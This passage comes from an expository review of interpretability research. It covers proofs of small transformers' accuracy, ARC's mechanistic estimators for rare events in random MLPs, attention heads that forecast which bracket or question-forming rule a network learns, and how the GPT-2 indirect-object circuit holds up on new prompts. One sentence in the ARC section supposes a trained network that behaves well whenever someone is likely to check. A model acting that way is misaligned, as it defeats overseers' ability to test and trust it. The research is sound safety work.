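| Sub-cubic | 70.2% (2²¹) | 67.4% (2²³) | 56.1% (2²⁴) |

The brute-force accuracies for 10 and 20 numbers are estimates from samples, because no one could carry out those proofs. With 20 numbers there are about 10³⁶ sequences, and running the network on all of them would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes.

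A random sample still gives a better estimate of average accuracy. For sequences of 20 numbers, the sample estimate is 99.5%, while the proof guarantees only that accuracy is at least 88.4%. But the proof also covers sequences that no sample will ever include. Because Gross and colleagues bound each group of sequences separately, they can also bound the accuracy on any other mixture of sequences, including one that an adversary has chosen.

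### How much the explanation contributes

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. They measured how much understanding a proof uses by counting the values it leaves unexplained, which have to be read off the network. The brute-force proof leaves about 2³⁰ values unexplained, the cubic proof about 2¹⁴ and the sub-cubic proof about 2¹³. By this measure, the shorter proofs use more understanding.

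These results weaken the case that knowing a circuit leads to better predictions. The cubic proof, which gives the best guarantee that is practical to compute, rests mainly on the network's design. Its argument about distractors holds for any one-layer transformer without neurons, whatever algorithm the network has learned. The sub-cubic proof relies on the full explanation and gives a weaker guarantee.

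Gross and colleagues reply that this is the usual drawback of compression. They argue that a fair comparison applies the same proof strategy to different networks, so that proof length stays fixed. Some of the shorter proofs replace the table of attention scores with a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. The more this pattern dominates a network's table, the more faithful the explanation is to that network. Among the 151 networks, those with more faithful explanations tended to get better guarantees. For the strategy where the trend was clearest, this measure of faithfulness accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantees. Gross and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, which seems right for a correlation of that size on one task.

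If faithful explanations give tighter bounds, researchers can use proofs to grade explanations found by other means. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging explanations of networks, recommends compact proofs for this because they test accuracy and simplicity together. The researchers who tried to prove the permutation networks' accuracy were grading an explanation this way.

Researchers can also use a proof to find which part of the network they don't understand. Gross and colleagues found no way to bound the copying step without heavy computation, apparently because they knew that the head copies but not how its weights do so. They concede that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the networks. They also left open whether the approach can scale to larger models, which they think depends on whether researchers can explain those models faithfully.

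### Small errors that add up

Suppose the part of a network we understand puts the right answer 5 points ahead, and each of 100 parts we don't understand raises or lowers that lead by 0.1 points. In the worst case, they all lower it, by 10 points in total, so we can't prove that the network answers correctly. If each part were equally likely to raise or lower the lead, independently of the others, their total effect would typically be about 1 point, and the chance of losing the whole lead would be about one in 3.5 million.

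Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors. The errors are structureless in that they look like noise, so no one can explain why they should cancel. They compound because a network feeds the result of one step into the next, and multiplying several pessimistic bounds makes the total grow faster than adding them would.

The attention scores in these one-layer networks come from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns in the network they studied most closely and examined the remainder. For any given last number, the remainder changed the difference between two attention scores by less than 1.85. Raising a number by one raises its score by about 7 on the same scale, so the remainder is harmless.

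But they knew this only because they had multiplied out all four matrices, which takes a lot of computation and is the step a shorter proof has to avoid. Their best method for avoiding it, which multiplies only some of the matrices, gave a limit of 5.67 instead of 1.85. Methods that treated the four matrices separately gave 43, 97 and 2,732. With a limit of 43, they could not rule out that a number six below the largest gets just as much attention. With 2,732, they could not rule this out for any number, since two numbers can differ by at most 63. Of two otherwise similar proofs, the one that used the method that gave 97 guaranteed an accuracy of only 29%, compared with 64% for the other.

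Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason, understandable to humans, why such errors do not build up across a network's layers. If so, a better explanation of the circuit would not help, because the difficulty lies outside it. They suggest giving up the guarantee and asking what the unexplained parts will typically do.

### Estimates in place of proofs

Mathematicians often make confident estimates of things they cannot prove. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of counting the primes among a trillion consecutive numbers, all so large that only about one in a billion is prime. A sensible estimate is 1,000, and it would be surprising if the true count were below 500 or above 2,000. Proving that the count lies within those bounds may be impossible without checking an unmanageable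 number of cases.

They want an algorithm that reasons in this way, which they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess at the expression's value based on those arguments. As with a proof checker, someone else has to supply the arguments. The estimator treats two parts of the expression as independent unless an argument shows a connection between them.

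Their running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no further information, each digit is estimated at 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate for the sum of all twenty is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty digits have been proved, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

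For a network, the expression could be its average accuracy, and the arguments would describe its circuit. The estimator could use the arguments for the parts researchers understand and treat the rest as independent noise. In the example with 100 unexplained parts, it would estimate their total to be about zero, instead of 10 points against the right answer.

The parts may not be independent. If all 100 moved together, the loss of 10 points would be real, and the estimate would not reflect it unless someone had supplied an argument about the connection. Christiano and colleagues therefore look for rules that a trustworthy estimator should satisfy. The main one is that it should not be able to predict its own errors, because if it could predict that an estimate was probably too low, it should already have raised it.

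They had trouble making this rule precise. One version requires the errors to average zero over a class of problems and to be unrelated to certain simple predictors. They proved that, even for a fairly simple class, computing the most straightforward estimator of this kind is as hard as counting the solutions of a difficult logic puzzle, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Approximate versions were feasible under some assumptions. An estimator that works for any expression is still hypothetical.

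### A contest with random sampling

Most of this work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also funded the project by Gross and colleagues. In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal: to estimate a network's average behaviour at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates why this would be useful with an imagined catastrophe that happens only when three conditions hold together. If each holds one time in a million and they are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find a single case. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, using about three million runs in all.

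ARC wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", a word it admits it cannot define exactly. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator may not assume that untested inputs will turn out like the tested ones. Suppose the estimator starts with an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, then runs 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. It may count those 100 results, but it must keep its estimate of 0 for all other inputs until it has an argument from the network's structure. An ordinary sampler would conclude that the average is 1. ARC is this strict because training might produce a network that behaves well whenever someone is likely to check.

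ARC has in mind explanations that an algorithm, rather than a person, would use to work out the estimate. They could be as long as the network's list of weights and just as hard to understand. An explanation like that would not compress the network in the way that Ayonrinde and Jaburi associate with understanding, and it would save work only because one calculation replaces a great many runs of the network.

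Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) ran the first large test of this idea in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, consists of layers of neurons with no attention. They used untrained MLPs with random weights and tried to estimate each network's average output over random inputs.

These methods estimate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. They start with the known distribution of the inputs and calculate, layer by layer, how the weights change it. A simple version tracks each neuron's average and how the neurons vary together. More elaborate versions also track some of the ways the activations depart from a bell curve, which takes more computation but usually gives a better estimate. The average calculated for the last layer is the final estimate. To check these estimates, Wu and colleagues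 ran about 17 billion random inputs through each network.

For networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), Wu and colleagues' best methods had about a thousandth of the squared error of sampling with the same number of operations. With four hidden layers, the advantage was roughly 10- to 100-fold. With eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. Errors build up with depth but shrink as the layers get wider. Wu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, their method beats sampling at any fixed depth once the network is wide enough. They counted arithmetic operations, not time, and their current code spends most of its running time on steps that hardly affect that count.

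The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues changed the networks so that the average output was the probability that a certain value exceeds 3. With 5,695 samples, ordinary sampling does worse than always guessing zero when the event is rarer than one in 5,695. Their method used a similar number of operations and had a typical error of under 30% for events a hundred times rarer. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about earlier work by some of the same researchers, also reports that methods using a model's internals beat naive sampling, and that the team then moved to simpler networks, such as random MLPs.

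Random weights suit an estimator that assumes independence, because training has not yet created relations among them. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than the usual method, perhaps because their estimates are reliable only for random weights and become less so as training proceeds. They leave trained networks as an open problem, and expect that solving it will require a record of the training, to separate what the network has learned from what is still random.

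ARC has since started a public contest with the machine learning competition company AIcrowd to improve the estimates for random MLPs. It has reported less progress on learned structure. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview, an ARC researcher writes that the organisation does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of that type. He thinks good toy examples would be a big step forward, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

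## Predicting which bracket-matching rule a network will follow

Gross and colleagues needed a lot of computation to guarantee the accuracy of networks with a single attention head. A way to forecast behaviour that takes less computation is to train many networks, see how each one treats unusual inputs, and look for an internal feature that accompanies each kind of treatment. If the feature also appears when a network processes ordinary inputs, a researcher can use it to forecast how a new network will treat unusual ones. Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* with 270 small transformers that judge strings of brackets.

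### Two rules that fit the same training data

Each network reads a string of opening and closing brackets and answers true or false. Two rules give the right answer for every training string. The equal-count rule makes a string true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening bracket, as in ordinary arithmetic.

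The difference is easiest to see from the depth of the string at each position j, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones:

d(j) = o(j) − c(j)

The equal-count rule requires only that the depth is zero at the end. The nesting rule also requires that the depth never falls below zero. In the string `())(`, the depth goes 1, 0, −1, 0. The equal-count rule accepts this string because it has two brackets of each kind, but the nesting rule rejects it because the third symbol closes a bracket that was never opened.

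Li and colleagues trained the networks on 200,000 different strings of up to 40 brackets, going through the set five times. Half the strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so either rule would classify them all correctly. The 1,000 test strings, such as )(, had equal counts of opening and closing brackets but bad nesting, so a network that counts accepts them all and one that checks nesting rejects them all.

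The networks had one, two or three layers, with two or four attention heads per layer. Li and colleagues trained them either without weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, or with one of two positive strengths of it. For each of the 18 combinations they trained 15 networks, using five sets of random starting weights and three orderings of the training strings. All 270 networks got at least 99% of new strings like those in training right, so accuracy on such strings could not show which rule a network had learned.

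### An unexpected third rule

The networks' answers to the test strings fell into three clusters. Networks in one cluster accepted nearly every string, as the equal-count rule requires, and 66 of them accepted all of the strings. Networks in another cluster rejected most of the strings, which is closer to the nesting rule, though few followed it strictly. Only 28 networks rejected at least 90% of the strings, and three rejected them all.

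The third cluster contained 18 networks that gave almost identical answers and rejected about 55% of the test strings. They accepted strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. This heuristic would get half of the false strings in the familiar set wrong, yet these networks answered at least 99% of that set correctly. They must have had another method that determined their answers on the familiar strings but not on the test set.

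Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic comes from a vestigial circuit, one that a network used early in training and no longer needs. All 18 networks had one layer and were trained without weight decay. Weight decay tends to remove parts that contribute nothing to training accuracy, and every one-layer network trained with it ended up counting. Many of the networks that ended up counting seem to have used the heuristic for part of training. This evidence is indirect, because they inferred the circuit from behaviour and could check the answers to individual strings at only five points in training. Whatever its origin, the heuristic had no detectable effect on familiar inputs but determined the answers on unfamiliar ones.

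Depth strongly influenced which rule a network learned. No one-layer network learned to nest, most two-layer networks leaned towards nesting, and three-layer networks varied widely. Weight decay favoured nesting in two-layer networks and counting in three-layer ones, so it did not consistently favour one rule as the simpler one. Chance also mattered, since changing only the starting weights or the order of the training strings shifted the share of rejected test strings by more than 90 percentage points in the most extreme case.

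### Heads that track depth

A network that only counts brackets does not have to detect where in the string the depth falls below zero. Li and colleagues therefore looked for attention heads that marked those positions, which they expected to find in networks that check nesting.

The network gives its answer at a marker after the last bracket, so the researchers examined how each head distributed its attention from that marker. A head tracks depth on a string if the positions of negative depth all get more attention than every other position, or all get less. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position. Such strings also occur in the familiar data, among those that both rules reject, so hierarchical heads can be found without using the test set.

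Nearly all the hierarchical heads were of two types. A violation-detecting head always attends more to positions of negative depth. A sign-matching head does so only if the string ends at a negative depth. Otherwise, it attends more to the other positions. In the string `())(`, only the third symbol is at negative depth and the final depth is zero, so a violation-detecting head attends most to the third symbol, while a sign-matching head attends more to the other three.

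Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on familiar strings went on to reject more than half of the test strings. However, only 68% of the networks that rejected more than half had such a head. This is unsurprising, because earlier work had shown that a transformer can check nesting with almost uniform attention.

Li and colleagues calculated those percentages on the same networks in which they had found the pattern. They also tested the sign on networks they had set aside, and compared it with two other predictors. One used the training settings alone: depth, number of heads and weight decay. The other combined five general statistics of a network's attention on familiar strings, such as how much fell on the last tenth of the string. They scored each predictor by its AUC-ROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen network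 that nests than to a randomly chosen one that doesn't. An AUC-ROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | Settings seen before | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For the first column, they fitted the predictors to 150 randomly chosen networks and tested them on the other 120. The training settings alone gave the best predictions, partly because the 270 networks included 90 with one layer, which never nest. For the second column, they held out all 30 networks that shared a depth and a weight decay. The training settings were then almost useless, while both internal predictors kept some of their predictive power.

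The internal predictors therefore help most with a network unlike those already studied, which is also where a forecast is most useful. But understanding what the heads track did not make the forecast more accurate, since the five statistics, which don't refer to depth or nesting, did slightly better. The hierarchical heads do give people a sign they can interpret, and a reason to expect the connection before seeing how any network treats the test strings.

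### A head that predicts nesting and hinders it

If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, ablating them should make a network worse at nesting. Li and colleagues ablated every head in a network, replacing its attention pattern with equal attention to all earlier symbols. They ablated all the heads together because some networks had several heads of the same type, and ablating different numbers of heads would have made the networks hard to compare.

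For this experiment they classified the heads by their behaviour on the test strings. Both types were associated with nesting about equally strongly. After ablation, networks with violation-detecting heads rejected fewer of the test strings, as expected, but networks with sign-matching heads rejected more. Flattening one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects, so other heads in the same networks probably don't fully explain the result.

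In these networks, sign-matching heads were associated with the nesting rule even though they worked against it. This may be because heads that fit the definition direct attention away from the rule-breaking symbols on every test string. Li and colleagues leave open why such heads exist. The heads may be a by-product of learning to nest, or they may help on familiar strings and malfunction on others. They are probably not vestigial, because weight decay made them more common.

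On familiar strings, the same ablation reduced accuracy by only about half a percent on average. Its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suspect that backup circuits compensate for the lost attention on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who tested the ablation only on familiar strings could therefore have underestimated its effect on the test set.

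This experiment is hard to use as an explanation of the forecasts because it classifies heads by their behaviour on the test strings. A researcher who has run the network on those strings can already read off its answers. A forecaster would have to classify heads on familiar strings, but the classification often changes on the test set, where a quarter of the heads that had been sign-matching became violation detectors. When Li and colleagues grouped the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting. The experiment therefore shows that a head can accompany a rule while hindering it, but not that the successful forecasts depended on such heads.

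### Turning statements into questions

A second experiment is better evidence that a sign can predict behaviour without causing it. Li and colleagues studied 79 small language models that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", the model has to produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It can do this by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb (the hierarchical rule). In all the training sentences, both rules picked out the same verb.

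The hierarchical and linear rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". The hierarchical rule gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while the linear rule moves "doesn't" instead and produces nonsense. All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences. They had the same design and training settings and differed almost only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data, so nobody could predict from these settings which rule a model would follow.

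The sign was an attention head in one of the first three of the model's six layers that attended to the main auxiliary when the model was about to write the question. A head counted if it gave that word more than a fifth of its attention on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. Li and colleagues' figures imply that about 45 of those 59 favoured the hierarchical rule on the new sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 models without one. On held-out models, the presence of such a head predicted the rule with an AUC-ROC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the same five attention statistics.

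Ablating these heads changed the average probability of choosing the main auxiliary on the new sentences by less than one percentage point, and accuracy on familiar sentences remained perfect. Unlike the sign-matching heads in the bracket networks, these heads did not hinder the rule, and Li and colleagues do not claim that such reversals are common. But they had identified the heads from familiar sentences alone, and the heads predicted the rule even though ablating them barely affected it.

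It is also unclear whether the heads detect the main auxiliary or the first auxiliary. These are always the same word in familiar sentences, so a head that detects the first auxiliary would pass the same test. The forecast works to some extent even though nobody knows which description is right.

### Realism and instrumentalism

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether a successful theory has to describe things that exist. Realists hold that the quarks in physicists' theories are real objects. Instrumentalists think that science aims to predict what people can observe, and that a quark may be just a convenient variable in the calculation.

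Most research on circuits leans towards realism. Williams and colleagues say that the search for underlying causal mechanisms partly defines the field. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes mechanistic realism as the view that a network implements a particular algorithm and that an explanation can be right or wrong about which one. A realist would want to know what a hierarchical head does before relying on it.

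Li and colleagues take the instrumentalist side, arguing that a network's algorithm can leave traces in its activations that are useful for prediction even if the algorithm does not use them. They liken their method to twin studies, which compare identical and fraternal twins. Such studies can be more informative than editing a single gene, because an edit may disrupt unrelated processes. In their view, anyone who can make useful inferences from the traces does not need a true account of the mechanism. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly recommends judging research by success at practical tasks, such as predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour.

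Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that success of this kind may not extend to other networks. They distinguish evidence that two things occur together, evidence that changing one changes the other, and evidence about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. The link between hierarchical heads and nesting is evidence of the first sort. The heads and the rule occurred together in these networks, but that gives no reason to expect the same in networks trained differently. They argue that success on one task supports a broader forecast only if it rules out other internal explanations that would work equally well on that task but fail elsewhere.

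They accept that signs can be informative without being causes. In one of their examples, researchers could read a word's part of speech from the activations of the language model BERT with over 97% accuracy, but removing the information they had used hardly affected the model's predictions. They argue that people who do not know why a sign works cannot say when it will stop working. The bracket networks give this objection some support, since the hierarchical heads' score fell from 0.85 to 0.73 when the training settings were new.

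However, causal evidence can also fail to carry over to new inputs, as the correlation of 0.24 between the two ablation results shows. Joshi and colleagues accept this, and say that an intervention establishes an effect only under the conditions tested. They want researchers to establish what all the explanations that fit the evidence have in common, but do not insist on finding the one true set of parts. They also want researchers to state the assumptions under which a result should generalise. This position is more modest than mechanistic realism and easier to reconcile with the many incompatible explanations that Méloux and colleagues found for a single tiny network.

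Some predictors based on causal structure do better than those based on activations alone. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) extracted the circuit that an image classifier uses for each class of object. Their score is high if each class keeps the same circuit across picture styles and different classes have different circuits. Across 48 classifiers, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on an unfamiliar style, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Three existing measures that compare activations reached at most 0.58. Huang and colleagues also found that causal features were the best predictors of whether a language model's answer would be correct.

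The result for image classifiers is still a correlation across a population of networks. Banerjee and colleagues prove that their score will recover the true ranking if it is calculated for enough kinds of picture, assuming that classifiers that generalise better have higher scores. They checked this assumption on their classifiers but did not prove it. So causes may be better predictors, but a forecaster still needs evidence that the predictor correlates with the behaviour.

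### What the method requires

To show that a sign is reliable, researchers need many networks whose behaviour on the new inputs they can check. Li and colleagues could train 270 networks because the largest had only about 153,000 weights. The 79 language models were larger, but still had only about 19 million weights each and a vocabulary of 71 tokens. Training as many large models would be very expensive, and Li and colleagues warn that single attention heads may have less distinct roles in large models. A sign found in small networks might therefore not be reliable in large ones.

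Both tasks are also synthetic. The researchers designed them so that two known rules would agree on all the training data, which let them write test inputs on which the rules disagree. For a model trained on ordinary text, no one has a list of the rules that fit its training data. Lee and colleagues still consider detecting failures on unfamiliar inputs a significant challenge for methods that look inside models.

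Even with brackets, the list of two rules was incomplete. Li and colleagues discovered a third, the first-symbol heuristic, by running the networks on the test strings and looking at their answers. They could not have found it by examining hierarchical heads, because no one-layer network had any, whether it counted or looked only at the first symbol.

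## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 on prompts it was not found on

Researchers can test their account of a circuit on a different kind of prompt from the one they used to find it, even when nobody can list the rules that fit a language model's training data. One of the most studied examples is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". They traced the model's prediction of the indirect object to 26 of its 144 attention heads.

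### How the circuit picks a name

The prompts came from 15 templates filled in with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the right name a higher score than the other name 99.3% of the time. The right name scored 3.56 higher on average, a difference that makes it about 35 times as probable as the other name.

This comparison leaves out every other word the model might produce. The right name had an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's accuracy on the task at about 80%, presumably because it counts any other word as a mistake.

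Wang and colleagues describe the circuit's algorithm in three steps: find the names in the prompt, discard any name that is repeated, and output the one that remains. They sort the 26 heads into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
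| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first one and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", pick up these signals and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | Take over much of the copying if the name movers are ablated |

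The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here John. These heads send the name movers two signals: which name is repeated and where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the signals with interchange interventions, replacing the heads' outputs with those from prompts where one or both signals pointed to the wrong name. Reversing the name signal reduced the right name's lead from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the position signal reduced it to −0.99, so that the model preferred "John", and reversing both reduced it to −3.16. The heads therefore pass on mainly a position, although the description in words mentions only names.

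To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues ablated all the other heads, replacing their activations with averages over similar prompts that named three different people. With only the circuit's heads intact, the model kept 87% of its lead for the correct name. They left the neurons in place, and the model needs those too. Ablating all the neurons after the first layer makes it score the wrong name above the correct one.

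Removing all three name movers reduced the lead by only 5%, far less than expected, because the backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues added those heads to the circuit and then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. In the worst case they found, the two leads differed by 3.09, nearly as much as the model's entire lead. The circuit therefore still lacked something that the model can use when some of its heads are removed.

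### Prompts that repeat both names

If the model identifies the right name by discarding the repeated one, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives Mary something. The model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% for ordinary prompts. When the added sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase.

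This prediction about how the unchanged model would behave on new inputs was correct. It was not obvious, because someone who knew nothing about the circuit might have expected a second mention of Mary to make "Mary" more likely. But Wang and colleagues concede that people could have found such simple prompts without knowing about the circuit.

The prediction was right about the direction of the effect but not its size. When both names are repeated, the algorithm discards both and has nothing left to output. Choosing between them at random would be right half the time, but the model preferred the right name in more than three-quarters of cases. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads were attending to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". That never happens with ordinary prompts, and their analysis did not cover it.

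In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) used similar prompts, some with a second mention of Mary ("Mary was happy") and others with a third ("Mary sat on a bench"). When a prompt mentions Mary three times and John twice, a rule that discards the most repeated name should output "John". They ran both the full model and the original circuit on 200 prompts of each kind.

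The table gives the average lead of the right name. The last column is for circuits that Nainani and colleagues extended to fit the new prompts.

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary mentioned once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Mary mentioned twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary mentioned three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The model's lead for the right name shrank with each extra mention but stayed positive. Nainani and colleagues say that with two mentions the model chose the right name about 89% of the time. A lead of 2.12 corresponds to the same probability, so they may have converted the average lead into a percentage instead of counting right answers. If so, the figure is not directly comparable with the error rate of 23.4%.

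The original circuit did much better than the model. With three mentions of Mary, its lead was more than two and a half times the model's. Someone who relied on the description in words would have underestimated the model, expecting it to fail, while someone who ran the circuit would have overestimated it, expecting it to do nearly as well as before.

### Why the circuit did better than the model

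The circuit succeeds because of how researchers test circuits. To run a circuit by itself, they replace the signal on every connection outside it with an average value. In ordinary prompts, "John" is the only repeated name, so the circuit's connections to the duplicate-detecting heads start only from the second "John". In the new prompts, the second "Mary" also affects those heads in the full model, but the test replaces its contribution with an average. The isolated circuit therefore gets no signal that "Mary" is repeated, and the S-inhibition heads steer attention away from "John" as usual.

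Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after S2, the label for the subject's second mention. They stress that it is a by-product of the test, not how GPT-2 handles these prompts. In the full model, for example, one of the four S-inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it strongly favours "John".

To find out what the full model does, Nainani and colleagues repeated the original search for important heads on the new prompts. They found the same 26 heads and no others. They also had to restore the connections from the extra mentions of Mary, adding 10 for the second mention and 10 more for the third to the original 110. The original connections therefore make up 92% and 85% of those in the two extended circuits. The overlap is high partly because they built the new circuits by adding to the old one.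 The extended circuits reproduce a little under 80% of the model's lead.

Adding ten connections cut the circuit's lead on prompts with two mentions of Mary from 2.72 to 1.62, even though the heads stayed the same. Someone who knew only which heads were involved could not have predicted this drop.

### The parts carried over but the rule did not

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This is true of its components, since the same heads perform the same kinds of function on the new prompts. But the verbal description of the algorithm fails when both names are repeated, because it leaves no name to output, while the model usually still favours the right one.

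The rule "output the name that was not mentioned last" fits the original prompts as well as the algorithm does, because in all of them the repeated name, "John", is also the last name mentioned and the subject of the final clause. On the prompts with extra mentions of Mary, this rule always outputs "Mary", the right answer, which the model also usually chooses. But the rule doesn't explain why the model's lead for "Mary" shrinks. The model's behaviour lies somewhere between the two rules, as one might expect if several heads each raise or lower the names' scores and the output depends on the total.

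Both the model and the extended circuit also do better when "Mary" comes before "John" in the opening clause, which neither rule predicts. Nainani and colleagues traced this to one of the previous-token heads, which attends much more to whichever name comes first. They also found that three of the four S-inhibition heads still favour the second "John" in the full model, which helps explain why the model performs as well as it does. They leave a full account of how the model chooses between two repeated names to future work.

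Knowing the parts still helped Nainani and colleagues decide where to look. They could start with 26 heads instead of 144, and the connections they needed to add were counterparts of ones already in the circuit. But they worked out what the heads do with two repeated names by running the model on prompts that contain them. In Anderson's terms, the circuit made the new behaviour easier to reduce to its parts, but nobody had used it to reconstruct that behaviour beforehand.

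### Ordinary prompts on which the circuit fails

The circuit can also fail on prompts of the original kind. The 87% figure is an average, so the circuit and the model can still give different answers on some prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the worst such prompts.

They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the probabilities that the model and the circuit gave to every possible next word. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and has no upper limit. If there were only two possible answers, and the model gave one of them a probability of 90% while the circuit gave it 10%, the divergence would be about 1.8.

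The circuit was run with the rest of the network's activations taken from a second prompt, which had different names but the same place and object. Across a million pairs of prompts, the average divergence between the circuit's output and the model's was 0.59, and half the pairs were below 0.42, so the circuit usually came fairly close to the model. But 1% of the pairs were above 2.49, one in a thousand above 3.85, and the worst reached 8.83. These figures do not measure how often the circuit and the model prefer different names, which would be more useful for forecasting.

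The worst prompts look ordinary. In one, Jacob and Stephen have fun at a house and Jacob gives Stephen a necklace. The model correctly predicts "Stephen", but the circuit confidently predicts "Jacob". In all ten worst cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list for these pairs, the model predicts the receiver and the circuit predicts the giver.

The object is a kiss or a necklace in seven of the ten cases, although these are only two of the eight objects in the dataset. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may be inactive in most contexts but active when the object is romantic. They have not identified any such parts, and the object is a basketball in two of the ten cases. If they are right, though, the circuit omits something that matters only for certain prompts, and the omission would barely affect a score averaged over all prompts.

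They also tried a harsher test, in which the second prompt could have a different place and object. They argue that this change should not matter, because nothing in the description of the circuit depends on either. The average divergence rose to 5.15, but this result is harder to interpret. In eight of the ten worst cases, the circuit's first choice was "them" rather than either name, and Wang and colleagues had measured only how well the circuit chose between the two names. The pairs with matching places and objects are a fairer test of Wang and colleagues' claim.

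The same researchers also tested a circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17", where the next two digits should be higher than 32. This circuit was less uneven, with an average divergence of 0.08 and a worst of 0.60 on matched pairs.

They also calculated that about 1,050 independent samples are enough to give an upper limit, with 95% confidence, for the divergence in all but the worst 1% of cases. No number of samples gives an upper limit for the worst case, and this same weakness of sampling led Gross and colleagues to try proofs.

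### Circuits found with different prompts

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Researchers now often use software that removes a network's connections one at a time and keeps only those whose removal changes the output by more than a set amount. This makes it easy to repeat the search with different prompts, and the resulting circuits often differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites Franco and colleagues, who found that different templates for the indirect-object task lead to systematically different circuits in GPT-2 small.

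If each kind of prompt used its own mechanism, a circuit found with one kind would help little in predicting the model's response to another. But the differences might also come from the search. If a network has two routes that do the same job, the software can remove either one, and a small change in the prompts may determine which one it keeps.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a simpler task. The model reads a series of random words, then some other words, then the start of the series again, and has to continue the series. They varied only how common the words were in the model's training data, using four frequency ranges and one mixture. They ran the search three times for each of these five sets of words on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, which produced 75 circuits.

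In the largest model, two circuits found with words from the same frequency range shared on average 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different ranges. Repeating the search with new words from the same range therefore changed the circuit almost as much as switching to rarer or more common words.

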